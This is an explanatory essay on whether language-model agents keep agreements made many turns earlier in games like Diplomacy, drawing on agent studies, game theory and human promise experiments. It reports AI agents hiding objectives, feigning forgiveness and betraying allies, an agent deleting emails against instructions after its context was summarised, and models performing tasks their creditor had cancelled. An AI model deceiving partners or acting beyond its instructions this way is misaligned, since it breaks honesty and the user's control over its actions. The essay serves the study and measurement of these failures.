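# Whether AI agents keep agreements made many turns earlier in long strategy games

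## What it means to keep an agreement over many turns, and how to measure it

In strategy board games such as Diplomacy and Risk, players form alliances, divide up territory and agree not to attack each other, but the rules don't make them keep their word. Agents built on large language models now play such games against one another and against people, negotiating in ordinary language. Some of their promises aren't seriously tested until many turns later.

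Suppose Yellow and Blue agree in turn 3 of a game not to attack each other, and each moves its troops to other borders. In turn 17, Yellow sees that one attack on Blue would win the game. The age of a promise is the number of turns between its making and its test, so Yellow's promise is now 14 turns old. Yellow can hold back and risk losing, or ask Blue to end the pact, which Blue has every reason to refuse. It can also attack, and the board will look the same whether Yellow knowingly breaks its promise or attacks because the message from turn 3 has dropped out of the text it works from.

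Something similar happened in a real game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified four-player version of Risk and ran it with six language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In one game, Yellow hid a conflicting objective from Blue in turn 3 and then allied with it. Blue attacked in mid-game, and Yellow pretended to forgive it. The two had renewed their alliance by turn 14, but in turn 17 Yellow betrayed Blue and won. The age of the broken promise is debatable, since it was about three turns old if the renewal counts as a new promise and well over ten if the original alliance counts.

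### The parts of a promise

An agreement is a deal containing at least one promise, which is one player's undertaking to another to do, or not to do, something later. A non-aggression pact between Yellow and Blue contains two promises, one from each player. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in computer science and gives a promise six parts: a debtor, a creditor, the action the debtor owes, the condition that must hold before it is owed, the window of time for doing it, and a release that would end the debt. In Yellow's promise, Yellow is the debtor, Blue is the creditor, and the action is leaving Blue's territories alone. The condition might be that Blue does the same, and the window might be the rest of the game.

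Players can leave most of an agreement's terms unstated, and these gaps matter more as the game goes on. For example, Yellow and its ally may not have said whether their pact lasts until the end of the game or only until Green is beaten. They don't need to know in turn 4, but by turn 17 the answer determines whether Yellow's attack breaks the pact.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, hold that only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or the governing rules, can release a promise. Green cannot cancel Yellow's promise to Blue, however strong Green is, and neither can Yellow. If Yellow announces in turn 16 that the pact is over, Blue gets a warning, but Yellow is still bound unless the terms allowed either side to withdraw on notice.

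Promises to act and promises to refrain also have to be checked differently over time. In *Tosca* (2017), a paper on software agents that exchange messages, a merchant's quote creates a promise to ship goods. If the customer pays within ten units of time, the merchant has five more units to ship, and shipping late violates the promise. If the customer pays late, the promise expires and the merchant owes nothing. This promise can be checked at a single moment, whereas a promise not to attack has to be checked on every turn in which an attack is possible. Until the period it covers ends, we can say at most that it has been kept so far.

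### Five ways a promise can end

An agent keeps a promise when it does what it owed, or refrains for as long as the promise runs. In a renegotiation, the two sides openly agree to change or end the agreement. Betrayal is knowingly acting against a promise that is still in force. A lapse is a failure to keep a promise because the agent forgot it or didn't consider it when deciding. A small group of tests for prospective memory (remembering to carry out an intention when its time comes) are designed to detect such lapses. Events can also make a promise irrelevant, as when Yellow has promised to spare Blue but Green eliminates Blue in turn 12.

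Formal systems for tracking commitments make most of these distinctions. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses nine statuses, including "discharged", "violated", "cancelled", "released" and "expired". "Discharged" corresponds to kept. "Cancelled" and "released" cover much of what renegotiation means here, and some overtaken promises would be marked "expired". But "violated" covers both betrayal and lapse, because this kind of record shows that a due action did not happen but not why.

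It is hard to tell afterwards why an agent broke an agreement, but many experiments make agents write private reasoning before they move, which provides some evidence. If Yellow breaks a pact after writing that Blue trusts it and has left a border open, that suggests betrayal. Reasoning that never mentions the pact suggests a lapse, though only weakly, since a model can take something into account without writing it down.

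Another approach is to remove the motive for breaking a promise. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues put six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to gpt-6.1-sol, into a simulated office chat. The assistant promises a colleague a small service, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and the agenda becomes final 7 or 26 steps later. In one condition, nobody cancels the request and the assistant gains nothing by ignoring it. Llama still failed to act in 64% of runs, gpt-6-luna in 36% and Qwen3.8-27B in 31%, compared with 8% for two other models. Some of these failures come from one flawed task, whose request left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, but the rest are hard to interpret as betrayals.

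Their data also hold a hint about age, and it is a mixed one. Across the conditions in which somebody tried to cancel or otherwise intervene, Llama dropped its promises far more often after the long gap than after the short one. Gemma-4-12B and gpt-6-luna dropped theirs somewhat less often, and pooled over all six models the difference was close to nil. (Dropping the promise was sometimes the right thing to do, because the creditor had cancelled it, so a lower figure after a long gap can mean that the model forgot the cancellation.)

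### How an agent carries a promise forward

At each decision, the surrounding program sends the language model a text, and the model chooses its move using only that text and what it learned in training. A promise made on turn 3 can therefore affect a later move only if the text includes it. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Designers have four common ways to get an old promise into it.

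The simplest way to give an agent access to its earlier agreements is to send it the full transcript. O'Neill and colleagues give each agent the history of the game as it saw it, including its own negotiations and earlier private rationales. Their games are short enough to allow this. Some 1,100 games produced 15.2 million tokens of negotiation (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly 13,000 per game, while current context windows hold several hundred thousand. A promise made on turn 3 therefore stays in the context, but it can still fail to influence the agent's decision because models tend to make poor use of material in the middle of a long text.

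When the transcript grows too long, the program can replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes how this works. At each compaction, the model or a second one reads the previous summary and everything that has happened since, then writes a new summary. The agent continues from its fixed instructions, the new summary and the most recent exchange, so the summary is its only record of the earlier period. A pact omitted from the summary is therefore lost unless somebody mentions it again, while an invented one persists because later steps treat whatever the summary contains as established.

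A diary works similarly, except that the agent writes it during play and usually adds new entries without overwriting old ones. Anything the agent leaves out of an entry is missing later. With retrieved notes, the program stores everything and searches it each turn for passages that look relevant. The pact remains in storage, but a search for "weak troops on the eastern border" may never return a friendly message from turn 3.

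Most of the evidence on what summaries lose comes from office and coding tasks, where the agent has to remember a user's instruction rather than a promise to a rival. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until told. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was in context.

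In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed instructions at the start of long records, which averaged between 120 and 519 turns depending on the dataset. The summaries retained 17% of these instructions. Instructions from late in the record survived more often in most settings, which suggests that older agreements are more likely to be lost.

The compactors in that test were mostly small open models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined stronger ones and found smaller losses with the same bias. In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. They lost 6% of the statements about what to build and 37% of the statements about what to leave alone. A non-aggression pact is of the second kind. It requires no action, so an agent summarising its plans has little use for it until it becomes relevant.

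Salle and colleagues also tracked three rules against cheating through repeated summaries written by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. If every summary had lost the same 31% of the remaining rules, only about 3% would have survived ten rounds, but about 36% did. The most likely explanation is that the average combines models with very different omission rates: GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. If a model omits few rules, a pact that survives its first summary may last a long time.

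The obvious remedy is to keep a separate list of obligations. When Wang and colleagues had a small model copy standing instructions into such a list and attached it to each summary, more than 90% of the instructions survived. But the list also has to record whether each promise still applies. In the office chat, when the colleague to whom Qwen3.5-9B owed a task directly cancelled it, the model still carried it out in 69% of runs. It would acknowledge the cancellation, then do the task anyway a few steps later.

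Letting the agents keep their own ledger almost eliminated this error in most models but introduced another. Without a rule about who may release a promise, the models recorded other people's interventions as valid releases in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs. In a strategy game, the equivalent would be Green telling Yellow that Blue no longer cares about the pact, and Yellow writing that down as fact. Adding a ledger to the rule raised gpt-6-luna's overall accuracy from 49% to 83%.

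### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the research uses the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, each sustaining one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each game year has a Spring and a Fall turn. Before each turn, the players talk in secret or in public, then secretly write orders, which all take effect at the same time. Under the quick-start rules from Renegade Game Studios, a publisher of the game, nothing players say in negotiation is binding when they write their orders.

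All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so one unit can't dislodge another alone. A second unit can add its strength through a support order. An army that moves from Brest to Picardy with the support of a fleet in the English Channel attacks with a strength of two and dislodges a single defender. The fleet may belong to another player, so much of the negotiation is about support. If a unit outside Picardy attacks the fleet, the attack cuts its support and the army's move fails, even though the ally ordered what it had promised. A fair check of promises therefore has to compare them with the orders, not the resulting map.

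A promise of support usually has to be kept within minutes, when the players write their next orders, while an agreement to keep armies out of a border province can last for years of game time. Players make both kinds of agreement in the same negotiations, so a count of "promises kept" can easily mix them.

### Why the age of a promise changes the answer

Two hypothetical agents show the effect of that mixing. Both make pacts that have no time limit and end only if the agent breaks them. Agent A breaks 10% of its surviving pacts every turn, while Agent B breaks 25% of its pacts immediately and none afterwards.

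| Age of the pact, in turns | Agent A: share still kept | Agent B: share still kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 3 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 59% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 75% |
| 14 | 23% | 75% |

A is more likely than B to be keeping the agreement after one turn (90% against 75%), but less likely after ten (about 35% against 75%). B overtakes A at the third turn. Blue wants a partner who will still be loyal in turn 17, so it should choose B. A would have looked like the better choice in a study that checked only the next turn.

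The follow-through rate is the share of checked promises that were kept. Pooling promises of different ages into a single rate does not show whether agents keep old ones. If a study checks some promises after one turn and the rest after ten, A has the higher pooled rate when fewer than about 27% of the checks are late, and B has the higher rate otherwise. The ranking therefore depends on how the researchers happened to sample.

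O'Neill and colleagues publish one pooled rate for each type of player, the number of agreements it honoured divided by the number it was obliged to honour. But their judge records each deal on a form with fields for timing and duration, so breaking the rate down by the age of the agreement looks feasible.

To answer the question, we need the break rate at each age, which is the share of pacts still in force at the start of a given turn that the agent breaks during that turn. This rate is 10% throughout for A, while for B it is 25% and then zero. The method also works when games stop early. Suppose half of A's games end after five turns and half after ten. Counting every pact still intact at the end of its game as kept gives a follow-through rate of 47%. That is well above the 35% that survive a full ten turns, because many games ended before their pacts could reach that age.

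Researchers also have to define a turn. O'Neill and colleagues count 4,427 turns in 162 games but only 1,300 rounds, where a round is one pass through all the players. A pact that has lasted eight rounds, the average length of a game in their study, has lasted about 27 turns.

### When a language model does the marking

Nobody wants to read thousands of negotiations by hand, so researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that labels transcripts. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of broken promises that the judge marks as broken, and specificity is the share of kept promises that it marks as kept. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how they distort a measured rate. Applied to broken promises, their formula is:

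measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge detects broken promises with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If agent A breaks 10 of 100 promises in the next turn, the judge catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 kept promises, so the published rate is 17%. If agent B breaks 25 of 100, the published rate is 27.5%. Both rates are too high, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.5.

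This is still a benign case, because the judge makes the same errors for both agents. But a judge may find it harder to connect a message from turn 3 with a breach in turn 17 than with one in turn 4. After ten turns, A has broken 65% of its pacts, mostly some time after making them, while B has broken 25%, all immediately. If the judge catches 80% of B's breaches but fewer than about 37% of A's, A gets the lower measured breach rate and looks more reliable. No study in this area seems to have measured how a judge's sensitivity changes with the age of a promise, and it would be worth doing.

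When the two error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered by subtracting the false alarm rate from the measured 17% and dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 10%. The error rates have to come from human labels, and in one of Lee and colleagues' examples it takes about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than ten points. The correction becomes useless with a weak judge, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces to the divisor. For the judge above, the divisor is 0.7, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of about 1.4 points in the corrected rate. For a judge that is right 55% of the time on both kinds of case, the divisor is 0.1, and the same error becomes ten points.

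*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions over many messages, describes a weak judge that caught about a fifth of the known types of defect. In the paper's rough illustration, a reported defect rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%, and a reported rate near zero is no evidence of good behaviour.

The judge often has to find the promises first, and errors at that stage change the number of promises used to calculate the rate of kept promises. Tang and colleagues checked their own system against 400 human labels. It caught 92% of the failures that the human labelers found, but only 69% of the cases it flagged were real. The component that searched for promises missed 31% of the replies that contained one. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy and colleagues track promises with two instances of gpt-4o. The first looks for promises,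 and when it finds several candidates, the researchers keep the one it is most confident about. This favors explicit promises, so the results can't show whether those are kept more or less often than vague ones.

### Which promises to count

Suppose an agent makes 100 promises. It keeps 50, betrays 15, lets 5 lapse and renegotiates 10, and the other 20 become moot when circumstances change. Its follow-through rate is 71% if the renegotiated and moot promises are excluded, 50% if they count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Excluding them seems the most sensible, provided that the study reports the number in each group separately. Otherwise, an agent could score 100% by renegotiating every promise it didn't want to keep, and readers couldn't tell.

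Promises that were never tempting to break also distort the rate, but less noticeably. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975), who designed the game, recommends pacts in which neighbours stay out of certain border spaces. For example, Germany and Russia might both keep out of Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea. None of these is a supply centre, so a player who breaks the pact captures nothing on the first move, and the victim has time to respond. Calhamer calls such alliances self-enforcing and notes that they tend to last, but this does not show that the players are honest.

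An agent can keep more of its promises overall than another agent but fewer of the ones it would gain from breaking. Suppose agents C and D each make 100 promises. C would gain from breaking 20 of them and breaks 10 of those, while D would gain from breaking 40 and breaks 12 of those. Neither breaks any others. C keeps 90% of its promises overall and D keeps 88%, but when there is something to gain from breaking a promise, C keeps 50% and D keeps 70%.

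A rough filter can easily exclude turns in which a player had no chance to break an agreement. In the game that O'Neill and colleagues designed, a player can attack only a neighbouring territory, and only from one that holds at least two armies, so a turn in which Yellow could not legally have attacked Blue does not test their pact. Measuring the incentive to break a pact is harder, because it requires estimating how much a player would gain by breaking its word at that moment, taking future retaliation into account.

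Accounting for temptation matters most for old promises, because the temptation to break a pact tends to grow late in the game. Calhamer advises players to betray an ally only when they can overwhelm the victim and prevent retaliation. Few players can do that early on, but near the end a single attack can win the game. Older pacts therefore tend to coincide with larger temptations, and a follow-through rate that falls with a pact's age may only reflect the approaching end of the game. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need pairs of positions that offer the same gain from betrayal, one with a pact made the previous turn and the other with a pact made ten turns earlier.

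## What game theory predicts about old promises

In standard game theory models, a pact's age does not in itself affect whether a rational player keeps it. The player compares the future payoff it expects from keeping the pact with what it expects from attacking, and neither depends on when the pact was made. If players do break old promises more often than new ones, something other than age must have changed.

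### When to believe a promise

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Cheap talk can still affect a game, because listeners may act on it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give two tests for whether to believe a stated plan. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

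Suppose Yellow and Blue want to drive Green out of a province in Diplomacy. One must attack and the other must support, and neither minds which it does. Yellow writes that it will attack. If Blue believes this and orders support, Yellow does best by attacking as announced. Yellow also has no reason to lie, since two attacks or two supports would achieve nothing, so the message is credible. Talk helps less if each wants to be the one who captures the province. Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and showed that cheap talk cannot fully coordinate them once their interests conflict even slightly.

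A promise not to attack fails both tests if the players meet only once. Farrell and Rabin show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two partners each choose whether to work hard or slack. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan promises Roberto that she will work hard. He should ignore the promise because she gets more by slacking whatever he does, and she wants him to believe her whether or not she means it.

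Some messages pass only one test. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who announces "stag" will want to hunt stag if the other believes her. But she also wants to be believed if she plans to hunt rabbits, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such an announcement isn't credible, but Farrell and Rabin suspect it would help a good deal in practice.

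Players also tell each other what they know, for example about Green's plans. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Under the paper's assumptions, messages become more informative as the players' preferences become more similar. Blue should therefore take Yellow's messages more seriously while Green threatens them both than after Green is gone, even if the wording is identical.

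### The condition for keeping a pact

If the players meet again, Blue can answer an attack by refusing to cooperate afterwards. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, describes a severe version called the grim strategy, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever.

Whether this threat is enough depends on four quantities. Let c be Yellow's payoff in each turn of peace, g its whole payoff in the turn in which it attacks, and p its payoff in each turn of the war that follows. Let d be the chance that the game continues after any given turn. If Yellow keeps the pact, it expects c + dc + d²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − d). If it attacks, it expects g now and p in every later turn. Keeping the pact is at least as good if

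c/(1 − d) ≥ g + dp/(1 − d)

which, when g is larger than p, is the same as d ≥ (g − c)/(g − p).

With c = 3, p = 1 and g = 5, the pact holds if d is at least 0.5. If Blue then moves its troops away and g rises to 9, the pact holds only if d is at least 0.75. At d = 0.6, the pact was worth keeping last turn but no longer is, even though Yellow's honesty hasn't changed.

This condition is a special case of the folk theorem, a family of results about games that go on indefinitely. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) explain in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force them down to. "Sustain" means that no player gains by deviating alone. The pact condition follows the simplest version, due to James Friedman, in which players punish a betrayal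 by going back to how they would play a single game. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin need an extra condition so that the group can reward players who punish a betrayal.

The folk theorem shows that a pact can last, but it doesn't guarantee that one will. Permanent war is also an equilibrium of the game between Yellow and Blue, however high d is. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only equilibrium when d is below one half, and cooperation also becomes possible once d reaches one half. So the theorem is compatible with agents that keep pacts for twenty turns and with agents that never keep one.

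Repetition doesn't make a promise very informative. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms, one of which proposes that both restrict output to keep prices high. If both firms expect retaliation for cheating, the proposal is self-committing. But it isn't self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut output. Similarly, if Yellow proposes a pact in turn 3, Blue learns little about Yellow's intentions. Blue would learn more if breaking a pact left the traitor much worse off than having no pact, because a player planning to attack would then have a reason not to propose one.

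### When players can see the end

Suppose everyone knows that turn 20 is the last. Neither player can punish an attack in turn 20, so both attack. In turn 19 they have no future cooperation to protect, so they attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. This argument, called backward induction, implies that rational players of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed, known length defect from the start.

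A temptation that both players can foresee has the same effect. If d is 0.6 and both know that g will rise from 5 to 9 in turn 17, they expect the pact to end then, so neither has a reason to keep it in turn 16. In theory, a pact can last for many turns and then break only if the temptation is unexpected or uncertain.

This is why experimenters often keep players from knowing which round will be the last. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in social dilemmas, uses a weighted coin flip after each round to determine whether there will be another.

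Yet people often do cooperate in long games of known length, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge. One explanation is that the players are slightly unsure about each other. Suppose Yellow thinks Blue may be loyal, meaning Blue will keep the pact until somebody attacks it. A disloyal Blue will keep the pact this turn and attack in the next. Payoffs are as before, with g = 5, and a player that keeps the pact while the other attacks gets 0. Yellow can either attack now or keep the pact until the last turn unless Blue attacks first.

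| Turns left | Yellow attacks now | Yellow waits, Blue is loyal | Yellow waits, Blue isn't loyal | Chance of loyalty that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 62 | 21 | 7% |
| 10 | 14 | 32 | 11 | 14% |
| 5 | 9 | 17 | 6 | 27% |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 43% |

With 20 turns left, a 7% chance that Blue is loyal is enough to keep Yellow peaceful, but with three turns left it takes 43%. A small chance of loyalty can therefore hold a pact together for most of a game and fail to do so near the end, when the pact happens to be old. However, Fudenberg and Maskin can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing what the players suspect about each other, so we would need to know the players' real suspicions to predict when a pact will break.

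Pacts are even harder to sustain in games with a single winner. If Yellow can win by attacking in turn 17, Blue will have no later turn in which to retaliate, so no value of d makes the pact worth keeping if Yellow cares only about winning. Once only two players are left, their interests are directly opposed, and neither should believe anything the other says about its plans, since a message that helps the speaker must hurt the listener. But while a third player is still strong, two allies who fight each other may let it win. We should expect pacts to last as long as that threat does, and to break once one ally can win alone. Blue's best protection at that stage is to keep enough troops on the border that a single attack can't decide the game.

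### What other players know and remember

Green can make betrayal less rewarding by refusing to deal with a player that has betrayed Blue. Suppose this reduces Yellow's payoff after an attack from 1 to 0. With g = 9, the minimum d needed to keep the pact then falls from 0.75 to about 0.67.

According to Tewolde and colleagues, this works only if players see enough of each other's past dealings and are likely to play again, possibly with new partners. They may also need to know the background to each betrayal. If Yellow attacks Blue because Blue had betrayed Green, the others should not punish Yellow, but a list of attacks alone wouldn't distinguish this from treachery. Telling the two apart is even harder in Diplomacy, because players negotiate in secret. Green sees Yellow's attack but not what Yellow had promised Blue, and Blue's complaint that Yellow broke its word is cheap talk from an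 interested party.

Tewolde and colleagues found that this kind of reputation was fragile among the six language models they tested. Cooperation that arose from repeated play deteriorated drastically when partners varied. The agents responded to records of past moves, so the finding concerns cooperation in general, not whether agents keep promises, old or new.

A threat to punish betrayal also works only if the victim remembers the betrayal. Standard theory assumes that players never forget what they have done or learned, but Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that this need not be true of artificial agents. They focus on agents that can prove they have deleted something, and see benefits in this, for example when bargainers hold out only to look tough. But an agent that forgets past offers can't sustain a threat based on reputation, and neither can one that accidentally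 loses its record of a betrayal. Suppose there is an even chance that Blue's summary omits Yellow's attack and Blue goes back to cooperating. Yellow's average payoff after attacking is then 2 instead of 1, and with g = 5 the pact needs a d of about 0.67 instead of 0.5. If Yellow can attack a forgetful Blue again, the pact is even weaker.

### When the victim would rather forgive

Another weakness of the grim strategy is that it also hurts the victim. After Yellow attacks, each side gets 1 per turn from war when it could get 3 from peace. Yellow can propose a return to peace, and Blue gains by accepting. But if Yellow expects Blue to accept, the threat of endless war doesn't deter the attack.

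Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask which agreements between two players survive renegotiation. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if play never reaches a point at which both players would be better off switching to another part of the same equilibrium. A peace agreement enforced by the threat of endless war fails this test because, once the war starts, both players would prefer to return to peace.

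In one solution to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats must then cooperate for a while as the victim defects, before both return to cooperation. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per turn and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner −1. The victim gets 3 per turn during this penance, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to end the penance early. If the offender refuses to cooperate, the penance starts again.

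A single turn of penance is enough if d is at least one third. A cheater gets 3 and then −1 instead of 2 and 2, so it gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next turn. When d is one third, the loss of 3 is worth 1 now, which cancels the gain. Refusing the penance brings the same gain and loss, because the offender gets 0 instead of −1 now and then −1 instead of 2 in the next turn. The grim strategy also needs a d of at least one third in this game, so using a punishment that won't be forgiven doesn't require a higher d.

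Other games are less favourable. Two firms that compete on price can share the largest possible profit under such an agreement only if each gets at least about 32% of it. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, renegotiation rules out every outcome except the one that players would reach in a single game. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that such cases are exceptional, and that patient players of almost any two-person game have some efficient agreement that passes the weak test. (Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's main theorem and repaired it, so the result stands.)

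In a strategy game, penance might mean that Yellow hands over a territory or leaves a border open. Blue can demand this in mid-game, when Yellow still has something to lose by refusing. Blue can't demand anything after an attack that wins Yellow the game or eliminates Blue.

### Keeping a promise that no longer pays

By turn 17, Yellow has already benefited from its pact with Blue, and it could lose the game by keeping its word. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player would keep it anyway. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it is rational to be disposed to keep agreements with others who are likely to keep theirs, because agents with this disposition can make deals that opportunists can't. Edward McClennen defended a similar view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His "resolute" agent chooses the best plan and carries it out, even if another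 action would give it a better outcome at some step.

Gauthier later added the limit that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than it would have been without the plan. Suppose Yellow would have had a 20% chance of winning without the pact. It now has a 30% chance if it keeps the pact and is certain to win if it attacks. By Gauthier's standard, Yellow should keep its word, because 30% is more than 20%. If keeping the pact left it with a 10% chance, it would be free to attack. An old promise could more easily fail this test than a new one, because circumstances have had longer to change.

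Critics reply that Yellow's past benefits give it no reason to act now. Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to become a reliable promise-keeper, but denied that this makes keeping every promise rational. Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle also involves a reason to form an intention but no reason to carry it out. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money in the morning and keep it even if you don't drink. Kavka thought that you couldn't form the intention, because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. A resolute agent supposedly can form it, and then drinks. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that if players can bind themselves this way, the model should include the binding as a move in the game.

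Gauthier's argument also holds only if other players can recognise a trustworthy agent at least some of the time. Blue can't read Yellow's private reasoning, so it must judge Yellow by its messages and past moves.

### Promises between people in the laboratory

Many people keep promises that a purely selfish player would break. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) describes an experiment in California in which player A could opt out, giving both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 and gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. Since B loses $4 by rolling, a selfish B would never roll, so A should opt out.

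Without messages, 44% of the B players chose to roll. When B could first send A a written note, 67% did. In a second version, where opting out paid each player $7, the rate rose from 25% to 49%. Across the two versions with notes from B, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. Part of this gap may exist because people who already intended to roll were more willing to promise. Notes from A to B made no significant difference.

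The players could have worried about what the experimenters would think of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun that used a double-blind procedure to prevent this, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the original experiment.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt. On their account, B keeps a promise because A now expects B to roll and B dislikes disappointing A. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this by separating the promise from the expectation. In sessions in Germany, 192 people exchanged messages in pairs, and the computer then picked one person from each pair to make the same choice about rolling. It gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat, but the partners didn't know whether they had been switched.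 A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not a switch had taken place.

Deciders who had made a promise and still had the same partner rolled in 73% of cases. When they faced a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, the rate was 54%, about the same as the 52% among deciders who had promised nothing and still had the same partner. The two groups of promisers did not differ significantly in their estimates of what their partner expected. So people seem to care about keeping their own word, and not only about meeting the other person's expectations.

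In both experiments, players made a promise and had to act on it in the same round, so the follow-through rates of 79% and 73% are for new promises. Over the eight rounds of a session, Vanberg's participants also became less likely to roll, although each promise was new and went to a new person. A study of old promises would have to separate that kind of decline from any effect of a promise's age.

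The pact condition can easily include a preference for keeping one's word. If Yellow loses the equivalent of 4 points by breaking a promise, an attack that gains 9 is worth only 5 to it, and the pact again holds at a d of 0.5 instead of 0.75. If that loss shrinks as the promise gets older, the promise's age itself matters, and Yellow might break an old pact in a position where it would have kept a new one.

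## Programs built to play Diplomacy

The designers of a Diplomacy program choose whether to build in a penalty for breaking promises, and in 2022 two groups published enough detail to show what they had chosen. Meta's program, Cicero, negotiated with people in ordinary English. DeepMind's agents agreed to formal contracts with one another, and some agents then broke them. Researchers now mostly use general-purpose language models to play the game, but the inner workings of these two older systems are easier to inspect.

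Researchers have written Diplomacy programs since the 1980s (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*). Most of the early ones followed hand-written rules, negotiated in a restricted code and played far worse than people. In 2019, a neural network that imitated human players beat the older programs by a wide margin, but it could play only the version of the game without messages.

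### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. The games stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908, after at most 16 movement turns, so no promise could be more than 15 turns old.

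Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on nearly 13 million messages from human games. A separate planner decided on the moves. In each turn, the two worked together like this:

1. Cicero predicted the other players' orders. A model of human play read the board, the recent moves and the conversation, and estimated what a person would do. The planner then shifted these estimates towards orders that would benefit the player in question, so an offer that was too good to be true carried less weight.
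2. It chose its own orders as the best reply to those predictions.
3. For each player it might write to, it put its own planned orders together with the orders it wanted from the other player, chosen from those the other was reasonably likely to give. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of plans an intent.
4. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.
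5. Whenever a message went out or came in, Cicero planned again. When time ran out, it submitted its latest orders.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England and proposes to end it. If England agrees and asks France to pull its fleet back, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England will retreat, and withdraws the fleet as agreed. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England demands that France also give up Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies where they are. Agreements did affect Cicero's play, at least in the turn it made them.

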